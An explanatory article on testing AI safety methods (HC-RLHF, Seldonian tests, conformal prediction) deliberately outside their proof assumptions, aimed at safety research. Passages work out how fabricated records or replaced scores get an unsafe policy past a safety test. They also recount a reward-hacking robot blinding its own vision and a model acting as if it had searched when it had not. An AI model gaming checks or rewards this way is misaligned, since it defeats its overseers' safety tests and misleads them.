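# Testing alignment methods on purpose outside the assumptions behind their proofs

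## What a proof promises and what happens outside it

Some methods for making artificial intelligence systems safe come with a theorem that the system's harm or error stays below a stated bound while certain conditions hold. A condition might be that at most a tenth of the feedback the system learns from is wrong, or that the data it meets in use resemble the data it trained on. Testing such a method outside its assumptions means breaking a condition on purpose, by a measured amount, and recording how much harm follows. The practice comes from statistics, and engineers who verify software and vehicles use their own versions of it.

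### An "if, then" statement

A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a method's harm or error stays within a bound whenever its assumptions hold. An *assumption* is any condition the proof uses.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), for example, reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. The proofs therefore don't apply when one of these libraries receives a 70-megabyte file, although the library may still handle it correctly.

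Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, write the logic as Ass → Gua, "assumptions imply guarantees". Synthesis is the automatic construction of controllers from a specification. The formula rules out only the case where the assumptions hold and the guarantee fails, so once the environment breaks an assumption, any behaviour satisfies it. Their example is a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, a controller built only to satisfy the formula could stop serving every plane and still count as correct, although ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would obviously be better.

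A method may still work when its guarantee no longer applies, but it may also do much worse just outside its assumptions than inside them. The second possibility is easier to overlook, because having a proof makes a method seem good in general. Finding out what happens outside the assumptions requires running the experiment or proving another theorem from weaker assumptions.

Bloem and colleagues add a worse case, in which the system itself violates the assumption and nothing in the formula discourages it. Similarly, a coach who promises to win the match provided no player gets injured can keep the promise by injuring a player.

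Many guarantees for AI also rest on a *world model*, a mathematical description of the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a research programme in which a proof shows that the AI system meets a safety specification relative to the world model. If the world model is wrong, the proof is still mathematically sound, but it describes a different environment from the real one. The specification matters as much, because a certificate establishes only the properties written into the specification, as Gopinath (2026) points out in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a famous correctness proof, publish the assumptions behind that proof. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users do not need to trust the compiler, but there may still be faults in the boot code, the cache handling and some handwritten assembly.

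### Rewards, regret and the degradation curve

Several of the methods concern an *agent*, a program that acts repeatedly in some environment. A *state* is the situation at one moment, an *action* is what the agent does there, and a *policy* is the rule that picks actions given states. The agent learns from numerical rewards. The *observed reward* is the signal it receives, which may be wrong as a measure of what the designers want, called the *true reward*. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when it finds no mess and switches off its own vision. It then gets a perfect observed reward even though the office is still dirty.

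*Regret* is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy would:

regret(π) = V(π*) − V(π)

Here V is the expected total true reward, π is the agent's policy and π* is the best policy. If the best policy would earn 100 and the agent earns 85, the regret is 15.

Other guarantees limit a *failure probability*, the chance that something unacceptable happens. These are hard to test because a single failure doesn't disprove a guarantee of at most 5% failures. Even when the true rate is exactly 5%, 100 independent trials produce eight or more failures about one time in eight.

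*Violation size* measures how far an assumption is from holding, in a stated unit such as the share of rewards that are wrong. A *degradation curve* plots harm or error against violation size. In a *gradual decline* (engineers often call it graceful degradation), small violations cause small increases in harm. In a *sudden failure*, harm jumps or rises very steeply at some violation size. Bloem and colleagues state as a design goal that a small violation of the assumptions should lead to only a small violation of the guarantees.

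### A car with slightly weak brakes

Whether a decline counts as gradual depends a good deal on what is plotted on the vertical axis. An example from school physics, involving a car, illustrates this.

A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall. The proof that it is safe assumes that its brakes decelerate it by at least 6 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, stopping distance is v²/2a, so the car needs at most 400/12 = 33.3 metres to stop, and the driver brakes exactly that far from the wall.

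Now weaken the brakes. The speed at the wall is √(v² − 2ad), where d is the 33.3 metres.

| Braking (m/s²) | Shortfall | Stopping distance (m) | Speed at the wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0% | 33.3 | 0 |
| 5.9 | 1.7% | 33.9 | 2.6 |
| 5.5 | 8.3% | 36.4 | 5.8 |
| 5.0 | 16.7% | 40.0 | 8.2 |
| 3.0 | 50% | 66.7 | 14.1 |

The design degrades gracefully in stopping distance, since the car needs only an extra 57 centimetres at 5.9 m/s², but not in impact speed. The formula for impact speed simplifies to 20√s, where s is the fraction of braking that is missing, and a square root is steepest at zero. Losing the first 1% of braking therefore adds 2 m/s of impact speed, while going from 16% missing to 17% adds only about 0.25 m/s.

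Harm can also be measured by impact energy, which is proportional to the square of speed and so rises in proportion to the shortfall. If a tester only counts collisions, the result jumps from never to always as soon as there is any shortfall. These measures all describe the same car, so saying that a method "degrades gracefully" means little without specifying which harm was measured.

If the wall is 5 metres further away, that margin lets the car stop in time unless braking drops below about 5.2 m/s². Between 5.2 and 6 m/s², the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies, but the car still doesn't hit the wall.

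Real driving proofs have this structure. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel and Mobileye used in their test fleet of self-driving cars, derives a safe following distance from several assumed figures, including the weakest braking the following car will ever manage. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) identified many conditions that could make braking weaker than assumed, including overheated brakes, puddle water on the brake rotor, worn tyres, sudden ice, and a lorry's cargo of slime eels spilled across the road. They also found that the original equation compared only the two cars' final stopping positions, so it missed collisions partway through braking, which can happen when the rear car has better brakes.

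A safety proof covers more situations if it assumes weaker brakes, but the car must then keep a longer following distance. Koopman and colleagues calculated this distance for two cars at 25 m/s, with the lead car able to brake at up to 0.7 g (g being the acceleration of gravity). If the follower can always brake at 0.6 g, it needs a gap of 26.9 metres. If it can count on only 0.3 g, the gap grows to 86.4 metres, and at 0.05 g, which is roughly ice, to 681.7 metres. A car whose proof covered every condition would have to keep such long gaps that nobody would want to drive it. Designers therefore have good reason to choose assumptions that will sometimes be false, so how the car behaves when they are false is part of the design.

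### Does it hold, how bad is it, and does anyone notice?

When an assumption fails, we need to find out whether the guarantee still holds, how much harm results, and whether anyone notices. The answer to one of these questions may not predict the answers to the others.

In a small experiment in *LRT-Diffusion* (2025), a robot's performance fell sharply before the false-positive rate exceeded its intended limit. The method uses a statistical test to steer a controller, here for a simulated hopping robot, and a calibration step is supposed to keep the test's false-positive rate under a chosen level, set at 10%. Calibration assumes that two noise sources have equal variance. The experiment deliberately broke this assumption by doubling and then tripling the standard deviation of one source without recalibrating. Doubling it raised the measured false-positive rate from 0.05% to 5.6%, still below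 the 10% limit, but reduced the robot's return, its total reward, from 361 to 128. Tripling it raised the rate to 14.9% and reduced the return to 71.

At double noise, the theorem no longer applied, but the false-positive rate was still within the promised 10%. The robot had lost about two thirds of its return. Anyone who measured only the error rate would have called the method robust to a violation of that size. Tests at the 5% and 1% levels followed the same pattern, staying within the limit at double noise and exceeding it at triple. This is one task with three data points, and the added noise might have hurt the robot with or without a guarantee, so the results are weak evidence of how fast such methods decline in general. They do show that an error rate can stay within its promised limit, by luck or because the limit is loose, while performance drops sharply.

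Detecting when a proof's assumptions fail is a separate engineering task. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) observe that developers cannot verify a program's assumptions about its environment before release, because they don't yet know what that environment will be. They add a monitor that checks the assumptions while the program runs. The monitor must also be verified, because the code that reads inputs may alter them before they reach the monitor.

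An alarm's value as a warning also depends on how closely the assumption tracks real danger. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) proves a bound that makes this precise. If e₁ and e₂ measure how loosely the model and the assumption track real danger, then the chance that the system is still safe once the assumption fails is at most e₁ + e₂. With values of 5% and 10%, that chance is at most 15%. The link is much weaker for the car with 5 spare metres, where a brake alarm at 5.9 m/s² would be accurate about the assumption but useless as a warning of a crash.

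Some assumptions can be violated without any visible sign. A common one in machine learning is *covariate shift*, under which the inputs may change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption untestable and worry that it could lead to silent failures. A method that gets worse gradually and without visible signs may well be worse than one that fails abruptly and visibly, because people can switch off a method they see failing.

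### George Box and the rowing boat

In 1947 the statistician George Box, then a student, had a summer job testing rubber and plastics at Imperial Chemical Industries. The standard analysis assumed that measurement errors were independent and followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). Box doubted both assumptions. A sample breaks at its weakest point, so breaking strengths should not form a bell curve, and plots of past data confirmed this.

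The doubt led to a 1953 paper in the journal *Biometrika*, which first used "robust" to mean insensitive to violated assumptions, as Box recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic*. The paper compared tests of whether groups have the same mean with tests of whether they have the same variance, or spread. Both kinds assume normal data, but the tests on means were far less affected than the tests on variances when the data were not normal.

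Boos and Brownie (2004), in *Comparing Variances and Other Measures of Dispersion*, quantify the difference. They measure the size of the violation by kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for normal data. At a kurtosis of 5, a variance test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 12.2% of the time when comparing two groups and 31.5% when comparing five. The error arises because the test is calibrated for the wrong variance. In large samples, the two-group test statistic has a variance of kurtosis minus 1, which is 4 here, but the test is calibrated for a variance of 2. More data does not correct this mismatch, though it does help tests of means, because averages drift towards the bell curve whatever the raw measurements look like.

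Their formula also gives the rest of the two-group curve, with a false alarm rate of about 9% at a kurtosis of 4 and about 21% at 9. The rate rises gradually, but at a kurtosis of 5 it is already more than twice the advertised rate.

Researchers had been using the variance test to check whether the test on means was safe to run. Box likened this to launching a rowing boat to learn whether the sea was calm enough for an ocean liner. His warning applies to any monitor more fragile than the thing it monitors.

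Box named robustness, but *On the history and use of some standard statistical models* (2008) credits the statistician Pearson with discovering the same split between means and variances earlier, through simulation studies. Even the test of a mean is robust only to some violations of its assumptions. The paper recalls a theorem by Bahadur and Savage that, for any sample size, some distribution makes the ordinary test of a mean give a false alarm almost every time.

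### Why safety methods need such tests

Statisticians have long accepted that models can be useful even when their assumptions are untrue. *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (2020) calls this idea robustness and treats it as central to modern statistics. AI safety needs robustness at least as much. Amodei and colleagues describe an "extremely brittle implicit contract" in most machine learning, under which a system need only perform well if the data in use have the same distribution as the data in training. They call this condition "difficult to check and rare in practice".

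Alignment methods with explicit proofs also rely on assumptions that may not hold in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a way of training language models on human judgements so that a safety constraint holds with high probability. The proof assumes that the estimates are normally distributed and that the prompts people send after release follow the same distribution as the training prompts. The paper acknowledges that prompts may change as language shifts and as adversaries adapt to get round the constraint.

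Five families of methods offer theorems whose assumptions researchers can break and measure:

- learning from corrupted rewards, where part of the feedback is wrong;
- safe exploration, where an agent must learn without entering dangerous states;
- conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers meant to contain the correct one at a stated rate;
- penalties on side effects, which discourage an agent from changing things relative to a default such as doing nothing;
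- methods that keep a model close to its starting point while it learns from an imperfect reward.

The proofs in these families rely on different assumptions, from the number of bad rewards to the choice of a default action, so each family needs its own unit for measuring violations.

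## Listing the assumptions a proof depends on

Before breaking an assumption, a tester needs a list of all of them. The numbered assumptions in a paper are a good start, but a proof usually depends on other conditions too. Some are in the definitions, some in how the developers gathered the data, and some in the link between the quantity in the theorem and the harm people care about.

A tester can find a proof's assumptions by reading it line by line and asking, at each step, what could be false that would make the step fail. For example, *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) states a theorem on the condition that every demographic group has a probability of at least zero, which is true of any group. The proof divides by each group's share of the relevant training examples, so that share must be above zero. The slip is small, but a tester who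 relied on the printed condition might never try the method on a population with a group missing from the training data.

It also helps to note which conditions the proof doesn't use. Those can fail without affecting the guarantee, although the method may become less useful.

### Four kinds of condition

Sorting the conditions helps, because a tester has to break each kind differently:

- numbers that the user feeds to the algorithm, such as a limit on how many records are corrupt or, in safe exploration, a limit on the norm (roughly, the size and wiggliness) of an unknown function;
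- structural conditions on the world, such as that people within each demographic group stay the same even if the groups change size;
- conditions on the data, such as that examples are independent draws from the situations the system will meet or, in conformal prediction, exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information;
- idealisations of the algorithm, where the proof describes a more perfect program than the one that runs.

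Giguere and colleagues' proof is also idealised. It uses the exact worst case over a range of possible populations, while their program searches for it numerically. Any difference between the algorithm in the proof and the program that ran is an *implementation gap*.

For each condition, the tester then asks whether anyone can check it before deployment, whether anyone can monitor it afterwards, and whether it is necessary or merely convenient for the proof. A condition is merely convenient if another argument gives a similar guarantee without it, though that argument usually requires more data or gives a looser bound.

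### How HC-RLHF decides that a model is safe

*Seldonian algorithms* make a good first case, because their proofs are short. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named them after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user writes down a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and picks a failure probability δ. The designer must then build an algorithm a that, given random data D, satisfies

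Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the data that the algorithm happens to receive. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of runs return an unacceptable model, but this does not guarantee that 95% of a model's answers are safe.

Thomas and colleagues wanted to move the burden of ensuring good behaviour from the user to the algorithm's designer. In 200 simulated trials, their algorithm for adjusting insulin doses never made dangerously low blood sugar more common. But the user still has to choose g, which defines bad behaviour, and the framework does not cover bad behaviour that the user never considered.

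*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the framework to language models, in a method called HC-RLHF. People first mark the more harmful of two responses to the same prompt. A *cost model* is then trained on these comparisons to give each response a number, with higher numbers for more harmful responses.

HC-RLHF then splits its prompts into two sets. It fine-tunes the language model on the candidate-selection set to be as helpful as possible while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold, normally zero. The candidate then answers the prompts in the safety-test set, and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF computes an *upper confidence bound*, which is the average test cost plus a margin for sampling error. If the bound is at or below zero, HC-RLHF returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution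 Found". The split matters because training searches through many models, and some would look safe on the training prompts by luck.

The safety proof is short. Suppose HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model. The model's true average cost is then above zero, but the model passed the test, so the upper bound on that cost was at or below zero. The true average is therefore above its upper bound, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid.

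No line of the proof refers to how training found the candidate, so the guarantee would hold even if the optimiser were poor and the two settings that control the pessimism (tuned by experiment to 4 and 2) were wrong. The method would just return "No Solution Found" more often.

### Nine conditions, one of them numbered

| Condition | Kind | Checkable before deployment? | Possible to monitor? | Does the proof need it? |
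|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost model measures real harm | World | Partly, with human ratings | Partly, by rating samples | No, but real safety does |
| An average cost of zero is acceptable | Number | Partly, with human ratings | Partly, by rating samples | No, but real safety does |
| Future prompts resemble the test prompts | Data | No | Partly | Yes |
| Test prompts are independent of each other | Data | Partly | Not applicable | Yes |
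| The test prompts played no part in training | Data | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Nobody corrupted the test data | Data | Partly | Not applicable | Yes |
| The average test cost follows a bell curve | Idealisation | Approximately | Not applicable | Convenient |
| The deployed program generates answers as the tested one did | Idealisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "No Solution Found" is a safe outcome | World | Yes, by testing the fallback | Yes | Yes, by definition |

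The bell-curve condition is the paper's only numbered assumption, and it is also the easiest condition to do without. An appendix replaces it with Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range for the costs.

The cost model is a bigger problem, because the theorem defines safety as a low average score from that model, even if the scores are wrong. A score of zero may not even mark the border between harmful and harmless. The cost model learns from comparisons, which depend only on the difference between two costs, so adding 3 to every cost would fit the human judgements equally well. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, included extra training terms that pushed up the costs of harmful responses and pushed down those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so nothing in its training objective ties zero to that border. Developers could check whether zero matches the border by asking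 people to rate responses that score near zero.

The paper's test of the guarantee could not reveal such a problem, because it used the same cost model to judge safety. HC-RLHF ran 30 times with δ = 0.1 and never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just below the promised 10%. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the test was never seen to reject a bad one. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, a GPT-4 model judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time. This is some evidence that HC-RLHF improved on Safe RLHF, but not that either model was safe enough.

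The proof also covers only one attempt. Developers who get "No Solution Found" will adjust the training and try again. If ten unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same test prompts adds another risk, since developers may gradually tune their models to those prompts.

Another gap shows up only in a line-by-line reading. The proof requires each test score to be an unbiased estimate of g, the average cost minus the threshold, but the printed algorithm never subtracts the threshold. This doesn't matter when the threshold is zero, but the experiments also used thresholds as low as −12. At that threshold, a program that followed the printed steps would accept a model with an average cost of −1, which is too high. The actual code may well subtract the threshold, but a tester should check.

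### When new kinds of prompt arrive

Some numbers show how the guarantee behaves when prompts change. Suppose costs lie between −1 and 1, the average test cost is −0.05, and δ is 0.05. With m test prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives

upper bound = average + 2 × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

With 1,000 prompts, the margin is 0.077, so the bound is 0.027 and HC-RLHF rejects the model. With 4,000 prompts, the margin is 0.039, so the bound is −0.011 and the model passes. The model starts to pass at about 2,400 prompts.

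The bell-curve assumption would reduce the number of prompts needed, at the risk that the margin is slightly too small. If the costs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin with 1,000 prompts shrinks to 0.026 and the model passes.

Now suppose that after release a share s of prompts is of a new kind, on which the model's average cost is 0.5. The overall average is

−0.05(1 − s) + 0.5s = −0.05 + 0.55s

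The average cost is −0.02 when s is 5%, crosses zero at about 9%, and reaches 0.005 at 10% and 0.06 at 20%. The guarantee fails at about 9%, but the harm grows linearly from the first new prompt, with no jump at that point.

This calculation assumes that the model's true average is −0.05, but the test only supports an average of at most −0.011. If the average is −0.011, a 2.2% share of new prompts is enough to raise it to zero. Attackers who choose prompts on which the cost is 1 would need only 1.1%.

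Spare room of this kind can matter a lot in practice. *CARE* (2026) presents a safety layer for AI-written medical summaries, with a 15% limit on one type of error. The researchers deliberately voided the guarantee by using thresholds from one dataset on another. The error rate still stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. They credit much of this to thresholds whose error rates had started well below the limit.

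An average also hides who bears the harm. The people sending the new prompts face an average cost of 0.5 however few of them there are, so the harm to them isn't gradual. An average can hide harm even without any shift. If 95% of prompts have a cost of −0.1 and 5% have a cost of 0.9, the average is exactly −0.05. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves a similar result for fine-tuning: the average loss of safety can stay within a limit while safety gets worse on a sizeable fraction of safety prompts.

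### One fabricated record

The assumption that the data is clean is easy to forget, because proofs usually describe the data as a random sample without further comment. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) measured how many fabricated records are needed for a bad policy to pass a Seldonian safety test.

Some tests evaluate a new policy using records collected under an old one. To correct for the difference between the policies, they weight each record by how much more likely it would be under the new policy than under the old. A record that is rare under the old policy and common under the new one can therefore get a very large weight. The best attack on these tests is to add copies of a record with the largest possible weight and a perfect outcome.

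Ozisik and Thomas tried this in a small grid maze and a diabetes simulator, each time with 1,500 genuine records and a new policy that was worse than the old one. Without fabricated records, the test approved the worse policy about 0% of the time. Under standard weighting, this rose to about 100% when they added 49 fabricated records, or 3.2% of the total. Under a variant that divides the weights by their sum, a single fabricated record was enough to cause the same rise.

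In round numbers, if 1,500 genuine records each have a weight of 1 and their outcomes average 0.145, a single fake with a weight of 10,000 and an outcome of 1 raises the weighted average to 0.89. The variant never had a strict guarantee, because dividing by the sum makes the estimates depend on each other, but it needs less data and so is more likely to be used. Only the result for 49 records bears on the theorem.

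HC-RLHF's safety test doesn't reweight old records, so it should be harder to fool in this way. In the example with 4,000 prompts, an attacker would have to replace about 338 scores, or 8.4%, with the lowest possible cost of −1 to get an unsafe model with an average cost of 0.05 through the test. An attacker who corrupted the cost model's training data instead could shift every score at once, and the safety test could not detect it.

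### Turning a condition into a number

When a theorem depends on a fragile condition, researchers often respond by proving one that needs only a weaker condition. The user then usually has to supply a number.

Ozisik and Thomas's fix, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the weights so that no record can count for too much. To set the cap, the user must specify an upper limit on the number of corrupt records and a desired level of security. In the diabetes simulator, with the correct number and a strict security level, it took 65 fabricated records to defeat the one-record variant, but one was again enough when the security level was loose.

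Giguere and colleagues do something similar for changing populations. Their Shifty algorithms let the user give a range for each demographic group's future share, and the safety test uses the worst mix within those ranges. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of applicants from one region and 30% from another, and the user wants at most 20% overall. Ignoring sampling error, the model is acceptable as long as the second region supplies no more than half of the applicants. If its share reaches 60%, the overall rate is 22%, so a somewhat wrong range does limited damage. But the ranges don't help if the rejection rates within a region change, because the proof still assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same.

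A wider range is safer but makes "No Solution Found" more likely. As Giguere and colleagues point out, an algorithm that always returned this result would satisfy the guarantee. Tests therefore need to count how often it occurs. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) compares Shifty with other methods but discards the runs in which Shifty found no solution, up to 5 out of 10 in some settings.

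### Theorems with a violation term

A theorem can also show how its guarantee weakens as an assumption fails. For example, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives limits on how much less fair a classifier can become when the population changes by a bounded amount, whatever the cause.

The simplest form subtracts the size of the violation from the guaranteed probability of success. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a method which succeeds with probability at least 1 − α still succeeds with probability at least 1 − α − ρ after a distribution shift of size ρ. The size ρ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event. For example, a shift of 0.03 lowers a 95% guarantee to 92%.

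The same idea applies to the HC-RLHF example. When costs lie between −1 and 1, a shift of size ρ can raise the average cost by at most 2ρ, so the certified bound of −0.011 covers any shift of up to about 0.6%. That is far below the 9% at which the example went wrong, because the theorem has to allow for the worst possible new prompts and an unlucky test sample.

A violation term can also be much steeper. Zhu, Wang and Lee (2023), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Surprise Bound*, study an agent that estimates long-term rewards using a fixed class of functions. Their main theorem assumes that the class always contains the exact answer to a basic calculation, namely the reward now plus the expected value of the next state. Real function classes rarely manage this, so a second theorem allows an error of up to ζ in every situation. The total regret, added up over T steps, is then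 at most of the order of

ι × H^{3/2} × √T + T × √(L₁ × H² × ζ × log T)

H is the number of steps in an episode. L₁, the "surprise bound", limits how much larger the squared gap between two functions can be in one situation than on average, and ι collects L₁ and terms for the complexity of the function class. Dividing by T gives the regret per step, whose first part shrinks towards zero as the agent gains experience, while the second does not.

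The second part grows with the square root of ζ, so reducing ζ a hundredfold reduces it only tenfold. With H = 10, L₁ = 10, a million steps and the unstated constant set to 1, the second part exceeds 1 per step once ζ is above about 0.00007. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can't lose more than 1 per step anyway, and the theorem gives no information for ζ above that value.

The user must also supply ζ in advance, because the algorithm uses it to decide how much to explore. If the user's guess is too low, this guarantee is lost as well. The formula is an upper limit, so the agent's real losses might rise much more slowly than √ζ.

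## Choosing how to break an assumption and what to compare against

A theorem with a violation term bounds how badly a method can do when its assumptions fail, whereas an experiment measures how badly it did under the violations the tester chose. A different choice of violations can make the same method look robust or fragile.

### Units and sizes

The obvious unit for measuring how far a test breaks an assumption is the one in the theorem. If a proof allows up to 10% wrong rewards, the tester measures the percentage of rewards that are wrong, and the assumption fails above 10%.

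Some theorems depend on a quantity that nobody can observe in practice. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) discusses SafeOpt, a method that searches for good solutions while avoiding unsafe ones. Its guarantee assumes a limit on the norm of the unknown safety function. A tester could measure the violation by dividing the true norm by the assumed limit, so that any ratio above 1 breaks the assumption. But users find the norm hard to specify because they don't know the function, so they can't easily say whether a ratio of 1.2 or 12 is realistic.

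In other cases, the setting that engineers control differs from the quantity in the proof. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested conformal prediction on language models answering multiple-choice questions. Calibration sets a threshold that decides which answers go into the prediction set, and the proof assumes that scores come from the same distribution during calibration and use. The study varied the models' temperature (which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers) and the precision of their stored numbers, in 12 combinations.

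The target was 90% coverage. On MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark, eight models run at one combination of low temperature and low precision averaged 90.2% coverage when calibrated at that same combination. Coverage averaged 63.9% over the 11 mismatched calibrations and 50.8% at the worst of them.

The difference in temperature predicts the damage poorly. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no consistent ordering of the combinations by severity, and similar mismatches lowered coverage on some datasets and raised it on others. The total variation distance between the two sets of scores relates more directly to the proof. Coverage is the probability of a single event, so a fall from 90% to about 51% means that this distance is at least 0.39. It makes sense to report both the temperature settings and the distance, since engineers can act on the settings and theorists can compare the distance with a bound.

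Next, the tester picks a series of sizes to test. For the 10% limit, 0, 5, 9, 10, 11, 13, 20 and 40% wrong rewards would be reasonable. If harm exceeds the bound at 5%, either the implementation doesn't match the proof or the tester has misread a condition. The close spacing around 10% helps catch a jump in harm, although a method that tolerates more than its proof guarantees may not fail until much later. The series should extend to levels that could occur in deployment. For example, if an audit of past feedback found 15% errors, a series that stopped at 13% would miss ordinary use.

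### Accident, attack or ordinary use

The damage done by a given number of errors depends on where they fall. In the earlier HC-RLHF example with 4,000 test prompts, an attacker could get an unsafe model through the safety test by replacing 338 scores with −1. Suppose a software fault instead replaces scores with random numbers between −1 and 1. These average zero, and the model needs an average of about −0.039 or lower to pass. Even if the fault replaced all 4,000 scores, the model would pass only about once in 90,000 tries. A tester who tried only random errors might conclude that the safety test can tolerate any amount of corruption.

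Random errors imitate accidents fairly well as long as nothing exploits them. But a learning agent may well exploit them, because training pushes it towards whatever earns reward, including states where the reward is too high by mistake. A few random errors can then have effects closer to those of a deliberate attack.

Worst-case placement is harder to arrange because testers rarely know which placement is worst. They search a limited set and report the worst one they find, which may be milder than the true worst case. Noise biases the result in the other direction, because the lowest of 11 noisy measurements is partly low by chance. Measuring the worst setting again on fresh data removes that bias.

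A third option is to use violations that occur naturally. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. This forecast assumes that people will talk to the new model much as they talked to the old one, which is never quite true.

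Williams and colleagues also tested a larger natural violation by replacing recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. A shift of two or three years in who was talking, and about what, made the forecasts less accurate but not useless. Natural violations are realistic, but the tester can't choose their size and may not be able to measure it.

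### Two violations at once

Testers should first break assumptions one at a time, because otherwise they can't tell which violation caused a failure. But testing each violation only on its own can miss a serious problem.

In a hypothetical system, a filter blocks harmful requests and a human reviewer checks whatever the filter lets through. Each safeguard independently misses 1% of harmful requests, so 0.01% get past both. The developers promise that at most 1% will. The filter's design assumes that requests are in English, and the reviewer's procedure assumes a short queue. Breaking either assumption raises that safeguard's miss rate to 20%.

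| Harmful requests that get past both | Short queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in English | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Requests in other languages | 0.2% | 4% |

Each violation looks harmless alone, since 0.2% is well within the promised limit, but together they produce about 4%, four times the limit. The miss rates multiply, so adding the two separate increases gives too low an estimate, about 0.4%.

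The number of tests grows quickly when conditions are broken in pairs. The nine conditions listed for HC-RLHF form 36 pairs. With five sizes for each condition, there are 45 single tests but 900 paired ones. It is sensible to start with violations that share a cause. In the invented system, a launch in a new country could bring both new languages and a longer queue.

Separating the effects of two causes also takes care. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and precision can each reduce coverage when the other is fixed. Their averages don't quite show this, because the averages hold a setting fixed in deployment but not in calibration. For any combination of temperature and precision in deployment, nine of the 11 mismatched calibrations use a different temperature, and six of those nine also use a different precision. To isolate precision, a tester would calibrate at the temperature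 used in deployment and change only the precision.

### What to run alongside

Suppose a method's proof assumes that at most 10% of rewards are wrong, the tester makes 20% of them wrong, and the agent does badly. To find out why, the tester needs other runs for comparison.

One comparison is a run of the method with its assumptions met, here with 10% wrong rewards. If the agent also does badly in that run, the violation isn't the main problem. Williams and colleagues had a control of this kind. Their largest error concerned the model's habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. The simulated environment, including its imitation of tools, was mainly responsible for the largest errors. Most of them remained when the simulation was repeated with conversations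 from GPT-5.4's own deployment, so a change in users wasn't the main cause. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The tester can also compare against the same method given the true information. The rewards stay 20% wrong, but the tester sets the method's limit to 20%. If it still does badly, the task is hard with that much bad data, and the wrong limit made little difference. Recalibrating at each noise level would help to show whether this was true of the robot experiment with doubled and tripled noise. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiment, recalibrating for the combination in use brought coverage back to 90.2%, so the mismatch had caused the drop.

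Comparing against a naive method shows whether the sophisticated one is still worth using when its guarantee no longer holds. Williams and colleagues used a naive forecast that each kind of bad behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. In a preregistered comparison (one specified in advance), their simulation beat this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and had no better average score. Most of its advantage came from the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it had the smaller error in eight of those. Testers of conformal prediction can use an even simpler baseline that always returns every possible answer. This baseline has perfect coverage but is useless, so testers should also report the size of the prediction sets.

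The last control is a violation that the tester already knows will cause failure. If the experiment doesn't detect that failure, it is too weak to show that other violations are harmless. For instance, a tester of HC-RLHF should check that its safety test rejects a plainly harmful model. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught the calculator habit before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

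### Keeping the true answer from the method

An experimenter needs the true reward to calculate regret, but the method must not use it, even indirectly. If the experimenter uses the true reward to tune the learning rate at each violation size, the tuning may offset some of the harm from the violation, and the method will look more robust than it would be in practice. Choosing the best of several training runs by true reward has the same effect.

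The opposite mistake is to judge the result by the signal that might be wrong. For example, the test of HC-RLHF's guarantee used the method's own cost model to judge the result.

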